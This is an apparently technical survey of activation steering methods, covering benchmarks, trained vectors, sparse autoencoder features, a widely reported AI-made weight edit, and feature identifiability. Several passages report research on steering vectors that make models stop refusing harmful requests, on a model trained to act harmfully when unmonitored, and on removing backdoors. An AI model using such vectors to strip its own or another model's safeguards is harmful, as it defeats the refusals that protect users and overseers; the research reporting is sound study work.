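### From averages to adapters

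The table orders the methods by how many numbers someone adjusts to get the target behaviour, for activations with 4,096 entries.

| Method | Numbers adjusted | What the adjustment aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | Nothing, apart from a search for the layer and strength |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0 for the behaviour | The dictionary aims to rebuild activations |
| Trained vector | 4,096 | More probable target responses |
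| Trained vector with a trained gate | About 8,200 | The same, with a suitable strength at each token |
| Adapter of rank 8 on one matrix | 65,536 | The same |
| Full fine-tuning of one matrix | 16.8 million | The same |

A gate is a small formula that computes how much of the vector to add from the current activation. The best-known adapter is LoRA, which freezes the weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Its effect depends on the input, but it can change the layer's output only along a few directions, eight in this case.

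LoReFT applies a similar idea directly to activations. With a single direction r of length 1, it computes

h → h + (w·h + b − r·h) r

where training sets r, w and the number b. The part of h along r was r·h, and afterwards it is w·h + b. Several simpler methods are special cases of this formula. If w equals r, it adds the constant vector br, which is ordinary steering. If w and b are both zero, it removes the direction r. If only w is zero, it holds the component along r at the value b.

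### One benchmark for all of them

Wu and colleagues built AXBENCH to compare such methods on the same tasks. They steered the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 at two layers each, which gave four tasks. Each task used 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder entries. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The steered model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers.

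A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and is zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although the ordinary averages are 1.33 for both. A model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

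| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
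| Sparse autoencoder, by label | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, by training examples | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Classifier weights | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Plain trained vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Training can evidently help a lot. ReFT-r1 adds a single vector, as the mean difference does, but scores more than twice as high. However, scores don't always rise with the number of trained values. LoReFT did better than full fine-tuning in both tasks that tested the two, and the vector trained only to make the target responses more probable came last. Prompting, which needs no further training, was well ahead on the larger model. Gemma's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so prompting relies on a large amount of earlier learning.

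The layer also matters. In the 9-billion-parameter model, ReFT-r1's score fell by more than a third between layers 20 and 31, and the mean difference's score fell by half. Choosing a bad layer can therefore cancel much of the gain from training a vector.

It is hard to judge consistency from these averages. No single answer can score 0.24 on this scale, but a method could average 0.24 by scoring 1.5 on 16% of answers and zero on the rest. The harmonic mean makes zeros common, so a low average probably means that many answers failed outright.

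The benchmark also tested how well each method could tell text that contained a concept from text that didn't. The mean difference was among the best methods on this test, scoring about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the same vector can work well for detecting a concept and still be a poor way to make a model write about it.

### How ReFT-r1 learns its vector

ReFT-r1 trains one vector w to do both jobs. For each token i, it first computes how strongly the concept seems to be present:

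aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w)

It then takes the k largest of these values in the text, averages them, and adds w to every activation at that strength:

hᵢ → hᵢ + (1/k)(sum of the k largest a's) w

Suppose four tokens have dot products of 3, −1, 1 and 0.5 with w. The a's are then 3, 0, 1 and 0.5. If k is 2, the mean of the two largest is 2, so 2w is added to every activation.

Gradient descent then minimises

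L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with the change applied) + λ · (sum of the other a's)

The first term is small when the changed model gives a high probability to each token of a reply that contains the concept. The second term, which is 0.5λ in the example, penalises any response to the concept outside the top k tokens. This pushes w towards a direction that gives no response on most of the text. After training, Wu and colleagues steer with w at a strength they choose by testing, as with any other steering vector.

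The plain trained vector has the same number of entries as ReFT-r1's and is also trained to make the responses probable, but its average score was 0.026, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1. The two methods differ in both the penalty and how they set the strength during training, and the table doesn't show which difference caused the gap. It does show that gradient descent isn't enough by itself.

### Choosing better dictionary features

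A sparse autoencoder's dictionary already contains thousands of candidate vectors, so one way to improve steering is to choose among them more carefully, without training anything new. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders scored low on AXBENCH partly because the vectors were poorly chosen. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users had tagged their own questions with subjects such as "baseball". For every dictionary entry, they measured how often it was active in each post and checked how well this predicted each tag. After dropping rare tags and entries that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches in each forum.

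On Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA did on AXBENCH, at least for several of the forums. A random sample of 100 entries with their usual machine-written labels scored about as badly as before. When the judge checked only whether the concept appeared in the answer, the gap between features and prompting mostly closed. Removing the filter for effects on the output made little difference, which surprised the researchers, because a feature can detect a subject without being able to produce it.

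With an "alcohol" feature active, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other criteria, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" feature active, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and scored 0. The judge also made some odd decisions, such as giving 0 for the concept when the model wrote a code comment in Spanish with a "Spain" feature active.

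This result doesn't overturn the benchmark's findings, for two reasons. AXBENCH starts from a concept and tests whether a method can produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start from a large pool of tags and keep those that some dictionary entry matches well. The dictionary may have no good entry for the particular concept someone needs. The tags also seem easier targets, since prompting scored higher with them too.

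It is also unclear whether the labelled data made the difference. Wu and colleagues had already tried choosing entries by their training examples, and it didn't help (0.157, compared with 0.165). Jørgensen and Hansen also picked the steering strength separately for each feature, using 20 instructions and 20 possible strengths, whereas by their account AXBENCH applied one strength to all features. In addition, they held the feature at a fixed value and used sparser dictionaries, though the sparsity made little difference. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the strength, which is itself fitted to the target behaviour.

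They describe steering with features as "controlled damage", and prompting still worked better overall. The method also didn't carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, where they couldn't get dictionary features to steer well.

### The shape of a change and the way to find it

The form of an intervention, such as a constant vector or a low-rank adapter, is a separate choice from the procedure used to set its values. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats the form, training objective, location and settings such as strength as separate decisions in designing a trained method. Comparing a mean difference with LoRA changes both the form and the procedure. Comparing a mean difference with ReFT-r1 keeps the form and changes the procedure, so that comparison is the better test of whether averaging is the problem.

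The earlier two-dimensional example shows how much the procedure can matter when the form stays the same. The readout vector was (1, −1), and the mean-difference vector was (2, −1), with length √5. Adding the mean-difference vector raises the margin by 3, or 1.34 per unit of length. A method that maximized the gain at a fixed length would choose the direction (1, −1) and get 1.41 per unit. The improvement is small because the mean difference already pointed nearly the right way. If the source examples had given a mean difference of (3, 2) instead, the gain would have been only 0.28 per unit, and training could have multiplied the effect by about five.

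But some faults come from the form of the intervention. In the earlier example of a curved response, f(x) = x(2 − x), where x is the activation's position along the steering direction. An input at x = 0 improves with any shift between 0 and 2. An input at x = 1.5 improves only with a shift between −1 and 0. No fixed shift along this direction helps both, however it is found. A shift of 1 − x, which depends on the input, moves both to the peak at x = 1. This is a different form of intervention, and it requires learning at least one more thing, the activation's current position.

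### Later trained vectors

*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) reviews the months after AXBENCH and finds promising methods but no breakthrough, since trained vectors and adapters still trailed prompting. Its strongest argument for them concerns suppression, which means keeping a concept out of the answer. RePS, which trains the intervention on preferences between responses, suppresses concepts as well as standard training does on Gemma 2 and better on the larger Gemma 3 models. It also withstands jailbreaks that defeat an instruction in the prompt. That makes sense because a user can write text that counteracts an instruction but can't remove a vector that someone else adds to the activations.

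Saving memory is a weaker argument for steering vectors than people often assume. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of context, a steering vector takes up about 0.02% as much memory as the stored context, and a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5%. The vector uses about 100 times less memory than the prompt, but both amounts are small, and the prompt's share shrinks as the context grows. Trained vectors also take work to make, store and build into the system that runs the model.

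Researchers have trained vectors on as little as a single prompt, adjusting the vector until a chosen continuation became more likely or less likely. In one test, they used a model deliberately trained to act harmfully whenever it seemed to be unmonitored. Adding the best vector, trained on one harmless prompt, made the model act harmfully on 93% of other harmless prompts, and subtracting it made the model behave well on 83% of harmful ones. A mean-difference vector had failed this test because both adding and subtracting it led to harmful choices.

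The results depended heavily on the choice of prompt. Of 24 vectors meant to stop Gemma 2 2B from refusing harmful requests, the best succeeded on 96.9% of test requests, but only three passed 70%. A vector for Llama 3.1 8B, tuned by looking at a few sample outputs, succeeded on 93.1%. Starting the model's answer with the words "Here's a step-by-step" worked on only 30%, so the vector did more than raise the probability of that phrase. One example can therefore be enough, but the vector has to be tested on other requests to find out whether that example was a good choice.

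Vectors trained on different examples also had very low cosine similarity with one another. Each came from a separate search for a vector that worked, so this result is better evidence than most of Venkatesh and Kurapath's own tests for their claim that many vectors can have much the same effect.

### Strength that varies from token to token

A prompt changes a model's activations more at some words than at others. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares the activations of Llama 3.2 3B with and without a sycophantic prompt, and finds that the difference is larger at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn either sycophantic or candid. Its method, PSR, learns to copy this pattern. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* describes PSR as a trained direction combined with a gate that depends on the current activation, with versions for one layer and for all layers.

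In the two worked examples from that study, a constant vector at layer 16 shifted the activations evenly, very unlike the uneven shift a prompt produces. By layer 26, the difference from the unsteered model had started to resemble the prompt's pattern. The later layers had apparently turned the constant shift into something closer to their usual response. This might help explain why constant vectors work as often as they do, though two examples are very little evidence.

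Other methods adjust the direction as well as the strength. ODESteer, also covered in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, trains a nonlinear function of the activation. It then moves the activation in several small steps, recalculating the direction at each step from the function's slope. This lets the activation follow a curved path, which adding a single vector can't do, but ODESteer has to learn more from the same examples.

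### Vectors the model has already learned

Steering vectors can be taken from a trained model's neurons without further training. Shone and Dunlap point out that a neuron already behaves like a gated steering vector, because it adds a fixed output vector in proportion to its activation. They steer the model by adding that vector themselves.

The difficulty is finding the right neuron among the hundreds of thousands in a model. Either a simple similarity search or a Claude model working as an agent picks one, using the passages that activate each neuron most, machine-written descriptions of it, and an estimate of which words its output promotes. Neurons picked this way matched trained methods at steering but were less good at detection. They generally beat keyword search at finding harmful text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

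This complicates any ranking by amount of learning. The intervention has no trained numbers of its own, yet it does as well as interventions that have thousands. One explanation is that the training has already happened. While a model learns to predict text, gradient descent adjusts each neuron's output vector according to its effect on the output, which is the very thing that averaging ignores. The dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder get no such signal, because they only have to rebuild activations. Choosing a neuron by what it promotes also uses information about outputs that a mean difference leaves out. It's a plausible account, but nobody has isolated the two effects. (Whether each neuron has one meaning is a separate question, and steering with its output doesn't require it.)

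### The Astra edit

In November 2026, a weight edit made without gradient descent drew wide attention. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. Qwen often repeats the same reasoning until it reaches its length limit. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, and that accuracy on a test of following instructions rose from 21% to 62%.

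Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through the arithmetic of the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged the activations over each kind of text and took the difference, scaled to length 1. This is an ordinary mean-difference vector, u. Astra then edited the matrices that write to the residual stream in layers 15 and 19. The output of such a matrix is a sum of its columns wⱼ, each multiplied by the activation hⱼ of one neuron, and the edit changed chosen columns by

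wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

At α = 1 the column loses its component along u. At α = 6 a component of 0.5 becomes −2.5, so a neuron that pushed towards looping now pushes away from it five times as hard.

Every column changes by some multiple of u. If vⱼ is the multiple for column j, the edited layer adds

(v·h) u

to its usual output at each token, where h is the list of neuron activations. The direction is always the same, and the strength depends on what the neurons are doing. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, concludes that the edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering, and that Astra acted as a clever researcher would with known methods and synthetic data.

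The logs also record what it took to find the edit. Barry's table of Astra's trials gives the accuracy on fresh batches of practice problems.

| Edit in layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| Top 64 columns in each layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Finding u took 15 minutes, while finding which columns to change and by how much took about eight hours. The complete run lasted 20 hours and included 80 Python runs and 50 requests to test the model, each of which could involve hundreds of problems. This was optimisation by trial and error, although no gradients were computed. Luck may also have played a part. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that Astra had only one attempt at each request budget, and that the attempt with 25 requests scored just 14.1%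 on MATH-500 and did worse than the attempt with 10 on the test of instructions.

Barry replaced the eight-hour search with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that takes a few minutes to solve here. Its solution is the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and barely moves productive tokens. The resulting edit used Astra's direction, changed an eighth as many weights, and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. The score was 47.8% when a simple repetition detector picked the texts for the direction.

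ZhiW improved the edit further by keeping Astra's direction fixed and training the part that sets the strength, which the post calls a sensing vector. In the post's comparison of sources for the direction, Astra's short invented texts worked much better than Qwen's own long answers. Like Ye and colleagues' experiments on source text, this suggests that people who want a better vector should look at their examples before trying a more elaborate method.

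### A constant vector after all

Input-dependent strength may not be necessary for this fault. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) added the comparison with gradient descent that the original experiment lacked. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, fine-tuning between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on its own correct answers raised accuracy from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough. Syed chose the weights with the largest gradients. Fine-tuning a similar number of randomly chosen weights gave an accuracy of only 16.3%.

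The largest gradients were concentrated on one input channel in each of the first three layers, and the values in those channels hardly vary. If a channel stays near c, changing its column of weights by δ adds about cδ to the output at every token, which amounts to a constant steering vector. Qwen has no bias terms, so a nearly constant channel served as a substitute for a bias during training. When Syed left the weights unchanged and added three fixed vectors to the residual stream, accuracy matched that of an edit confined to those channels.

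Astra's edit scored higher than Syed's with a limit of 32,768 tokens (52.1% compared with about 45.7%), but lower with limits of up to 16,000 tokens, and much lower at 4,096 (6.7% compared with 39.5%). Astra's edit combined with Syed's at half strength scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens. This is unusually good, since many attempts to combine steering vectors have ended in interference. Perhaps the combination worked because both edits help the model finish its reasoning and neither pushes it toward a competing style.

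All these gains came from removing an obstacle that kept the model from using an ability it already had. Astra's edits to Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raised its accuracy from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) also reports that the unedited Qwen scores 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. Changing one setting therefore gives about the same score as Astra's edit, although the combined edit appears to do better than either.

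### What a better vector can't fix

Training the intervention is the most reliable way to fix weak effects. A mean difference may point partly in the wrong direction, and a method that gets feedback from the model's output can correct this without changing the form of the intervention. The clearest evidence is that ReFT-r1 outperforms the mean difference on AXBENCH. Tuning the strength for each feature probably brings some of the same benefit with much less effort.

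There is much less evidence about reversed effects. AXBENCH reports average scores, so its results don't show whether ReFT-r1 leaves fewer anti-steerable inputs than a mean-difference vector or only has a larger effect on the inputs that already responded. If the response is curved, as in the earlier example, any constant vector will have the wrong effect on some inputs. A gated vector could avoid that if the training examples include enough inputs of both kinds for the gate to learn the difference.

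The training objective also rewards only the right output, however the model produces it, so training does nothing to make a vector represent a feature. This is why Hewitt could train one vector to steer for four tasks at four strengths. Shukla's comparison of trained vectors with dictionary features suggests the same. A trained vector may well be more dependable on inputs like those in its training set but harder to interpret.

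The form of the intervention may matter more for how well the effect generalises to other kinds of input. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning two copies of a model on a narrow set of examples, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite. Adding the difference between their weight changes to the original model often generalised further than activation steering. But this requires two rounds of fine-tuning and changes the weights.

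Sometimes an intervention fails because the person building it lacks the necessary information. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They tested 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six general questions, which Anthropic had previously used to detect such models, did no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. Gradient descent would face the same problem, because it needs examples of the behaviour it is supposed to change. *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests could miss damage that was obvious in the models' written answers, so a vector trained or tuned on such tests could appear safe but still make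 the model's writing worse.

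## What makes features separable, and what data can identify them

When Anthropic increased the activation of a gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's age bias also rose. A second control might cancel such a side effect, depending on how each behaviour responds to each control and whether those responses stay the same across inputs.

### The response matrix

Suppose an experimenter sets the strengths of two steering vectors and scores each answer for politeness and length. The two strengths are the controls, and the two scores measure the behaviours. The entry in row i and column j of the response matrix R is the change in behaviour i per unit of control j.

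| | Control 1 | Control 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Length | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each control affects both behaviours. But if the experimenter sets control 1 to 1.4 and control 2 to −0.2, politeness changes by

0.8 × 1.4 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 1

and length changes by

0.1 × 1.4 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = 0

Settings of −1.2 and 1.6 instead change length by 1 and leave politeness unchanged. The two pairs of settings are the columns of the inverse matrix R⁻¹.

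If responses were linear and the same for every input, an experimenter could separate mixed controls by measuring R once and inverting it. This would give a separate control for each behaviour without any training. With two behaviours, the method fails only if one row of R is a multiple of the other. For example, if the row for politeness were (0.8, 0.6) and the row for length were (0.4, 0.3), length would change half as much as politeness whatever the settings.

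Problems arise when R changes with the input. Suppose that on a second prompt the length row is (0.5, 0.7) and the politeness row stays the same. The settings that worked before now change length by 0.56. Inverting the average of the two matrices gives settings of about 1.84 and −0.79. These raise politeness by 1 on both prompts, but length falls by 0.37 on the first and rises by 0.37 on the second. The average side effect is zero even though both answers change in length. No fixed settings leave length unchanged on both prompts unless both settings are zero.

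More controls help up to a point. A steering vector with 4,096 adjustable entries can usually satisfy 4,096 linear conditions, which is enough to fix two behaviours on 2,048 prompts, but it might still fail on the next prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath write the Jacobian as J(x) because it depends on the prompt x, and R therefore depends on x too. The case for further learning is that R changes with the input, so either the intervention has to learn to adjust to each input, or training has to make the model respond more uniformly.

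### Readable, steerable, separable and identifiable

People often treat four properties of a feature as if they were one.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Readable | A classifier can recover the feature from the activations |
| Steerable | Some change to the activations moves the related behaviour as intended |
| Separable | Some change moves that behaviour and leaves the others the same |
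| Identifiable | The available data allow only one answer to which direction is the feature, up to harmless changes such as rescaling |

A feature can be readable without being steerable. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 two scores. Both use the list of tokens that a feature's dictionary vector promotes most when the model's final readout is applied to it. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much turning the feature up raises the probability of the listed tokens.

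A feature for the word "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair. Features generally had high input scores in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third.

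Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective on AXBENCH. Part of that gain does not come from the filter. On the 9-billion-parameter model at layer 20, their score without the filter was 0.293, already above the 0.191 in the original benchmark results, and the strictest filter raised it to 0.546. At layer 31, the filter raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that a filter for effects on the output made little difference to their features. Readable and steerable features often coincide. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most similar to a classifier's direction consistently rank near the top when different methods select features for steering.

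In the matrix with proportional rows, politeness is steerable but not separable, because any change to the controls that shifts politeness also shifts length. A separable feature may also not be identifiable. Someone who can score politeness and length can find the settings that separate them, but someone who has only unlabelled activations may have no way to tell those settings from any others. A feature can also be identifiable without being steerable. For example, labelled examples could identify the direction in which a model stores a date, even if no later layer uses the date and changing it has no effect.

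Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply similar distinctions to refusal. If activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal can be read from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

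### Learning features together with the actions that change them

Inverting R adjusts the controls but takes the behaviours as given, whereas an older line of work adjusts both. In *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), Valentin Thomas, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues studied an agent that sees images of a small world and can act in it. An encoder f turns each image s into a list of features f₁, f₂, …, and a decoder g rebuilds the image from them. Each feature fₖ has its own policy πₖ, a rule for choosing actions that is meant to change only that feature.

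The reward for this is called selectivity. If action a turns image s into image s′, the selectivity of feature k is the expected value of

|fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)|

which is feature k's share of the total change. If the controls in the first matrix were actions and the behaviours were features, control 1 would have a selectivity of 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for the first feature. Control 2 would have 0.7/1.3 = 0.54 for the second. Both would reach 1 if the off-diagonal entries of R were zero.

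Training minimises

E[½‖s − g(f(s))‖²] − λ Σₖ E[Σₐ πₖ(a|s) sel(s, a, k)]

The first term is the error in rebuilding the image, and λ weights the reward for selectivity. The encoder is trained on both terms, so the features shift towards whatever the actions can change separately.

In the simplest experiment, four actions moved a 2 × 2 square around a 12 × 12 grid. Two of the four learned features tracked the square's vertical position and two tracked its horizontal position. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the images equally well but didn't separate the two coordinates. The method also worked when up to half of the actions failed or were replaced by random ones. In a world with two movable digits, training on selectivity alone recovered all four coordinates almost linearly, though learning was slower without the reconstruction term.

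Redundant actions caused no trouble in *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work. It included two identical "move down" actions, and the policy for the corresponding feature could use either.

However, the method learns features that match the agent's available actions, and these may not be the features a person would name. Suppose the square could move only diagonally, by (1, 1) or (1, −1). Each move would change both x and y by 1, so x and y would each have a selectivity of 0.5, while x + y and x − y would each have a selectivity of 1. The method would then learn x + y and x − y.

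It also misses anything the agent can't control. *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018) found that the method ignored obstacles, and added a second network to represent them. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, split the representation into two parts. The model predicts the next value of the first part from the current state and the action, and the next value of the second from its current value alone. In mazes, the first part encoded the agent's position and the second encoded the layout of the walls.

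Training was unreliable even in these tiny worlds. Thomas, Bengio and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, extended the method to sequences of three actions, but reported that learning was unstable and often found only some of the factors. Scenes with a varying number of objects raise a further problem, because a fixed "colour" feature doesn't specify which object has that colour.

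### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Actions and labels take effort to collect, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even a large collection of data is not enough to find separate features without them, unless we make further assumptions.

The proof uses a rotation. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow a standard normal distribution. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

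y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since y₁² + y₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new pair has the same distribution as the old one, so y₁ and y₂ are also independent. But changing z₁ alone changes both y₁ and y₂. No one can tell from the data whether the z's or the y's generated it, because either pair could have.

If the factors have other distributions, a separate transformation first gives each one a normal distribution. The rotation then mixes them, and the reverse transformations restore the original distributions. This works for any two or more independent factors with a joint density, and infinitely many rotations are suitable.

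Assumptions beyond those in the theorem can break the symmetry. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, they fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. The rotated factors are no longer independent, since y₁ can reach its maximum only when y₂ is 0. If the factors are also known to mix linearly, the data are enough to identify the original axes. Sparse autoencoders rely on a different assumption, that most features are exactly zero on any given input. Such features have no density, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out, different sparse dictionaries can do about equally well on the training objective, so sparsity alone doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

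Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to separate factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in separation scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. They suggest learning by interaction, which Thomas and colleagues had tried, as one promising alternative.

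Even measuring separation usually requires knowing the true factors. In a longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues divide the usual scores into two groups. Some are computed by changing one true factor and observing the learned features. Others are computed from a table of how strongly each factor is statistically related to each feature, by comparing the largest entries. Such a table looks like R, but it shows which features can be read, not how changing them affects behaviour.

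### What restores identifiability

Interventions on the factors can break the symmetry. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of images of two balls, where the first ball's position influences the second's. Suppose we add a set of images in which the second ball's height stays fixed while everything else varies. The encoder is then required to have one output that stays constant across that set.

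To see why this helps, suppose the encoder has already recovered the factors up to a linear mixture, and its first output is 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. If the new images hold z₁ fixed while z₂ varies, this output varies too. Keeping it constant requires reducing the 0.6 to zero, which leaves a rescaled copy of z₁. The images don't need labels for which factor was fixed or at what value. The proof assumes that a polynomial maps the factors to images. For other smooth functions, each factor needs several interventions at different values, and the recovery is only approximate.

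Weaker interventions on a factor give weaker guarantees that it can be separated from the others. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a perfect intervention replaces a factor's usual causes with a fixed distribution, while an imperfect one changes how the factor responds to its causes without cutting them off. Ahuja and colleagues prove that when an intervention doesn't hold the factor constant, the learned version may still be mixed with a few other factors. Data from varied environments can help even when nobody knows which factor changed in each. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves this for two factors, given ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each.

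Sparse changes, in which two texts differ in several concepts but not all of them, are closer to what language data can offer. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of this kind, where the concepts that differ are unknown. It trains an autoencoder on the difference between the two texts' activations and limits how many concepts the autoencoder may use to describe each difference.

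Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic and a third in both. A dictionary with one vector for each concept needs an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 entries per pair. A dictionary of mixtures, such as sentiment plus topic and sentiment minus topic, needs 2 for nearly every pair. The limit on entries therefore favours the unmixed dictionary. But if sentiment and topic always changed together, both dictionaries would need 2, and the data would give no reason to prefer either.

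The theorem has four main conditions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that vary have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- The changes cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes to all the others.

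With three concepts, the last condition holds even if every pair changes two of them, as long as all three combinations occur. Without the limit on entries, the first three conditions identify the concepts only up to a linear mixture. An experimenter could steer with the resulting vectors but would need labelled examples to unmix them, just as inverting R requires someone to score the behaviours first.

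Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues compared the method with a public sparse autoencoder and with linear classifiers trained on labels, using Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how closely the best-matching learned features correlated with the labelled concepts, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Sparse changes | Public sparse autoencoder | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
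| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage over the ordinary autoencoder is large on the artificial word pairs but almost disappears for refusal and TruthfulQA. Using labelled data works better on all four real datasets, and by a wide margin on three of them. Anyone who already knows which concept they want is probably better off labelling examples of it.

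### How far the theorems reach

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that guarantees are worth having even when a method already seems to work, because people then know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false. This helps only if someone can check the assumptions.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a device whose true factors they controlled. A camera photographed a coloured light through two rotating polarisers, so five numbers determined each image, apart from noise. One method, which uses an intervention on each factor, scored 0.89 for recovery on simulated images but 0.29 on real photographs. An ordinary network trained on labels recovered the factors reliably, so the photographs did contain the information. Another method failed to separate the two polariser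 angles, even when its inputs included a sensor reading that almost perfectly matched one of them.

Gamella and colleagues blame noise for the first method's failure, which may be less of a problem in a language model because its activations can be recorded exactly. Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues mostly used activations from the final layer, where the linear assumption has the best theoretical support, but most steering is applied to earlier layers. Their theorem also assumes that the number of varying concepts is known, which it never is for ordinary text. When they allowed more learned directions than there were concepts, recovery dropped substantially but steering accuracy rose, which is some evidence against the idea that better identification leads to better steering. They also measured steering accuracy mainly by how closely a steered activation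 matched the target activation, not by what the model then wrote.

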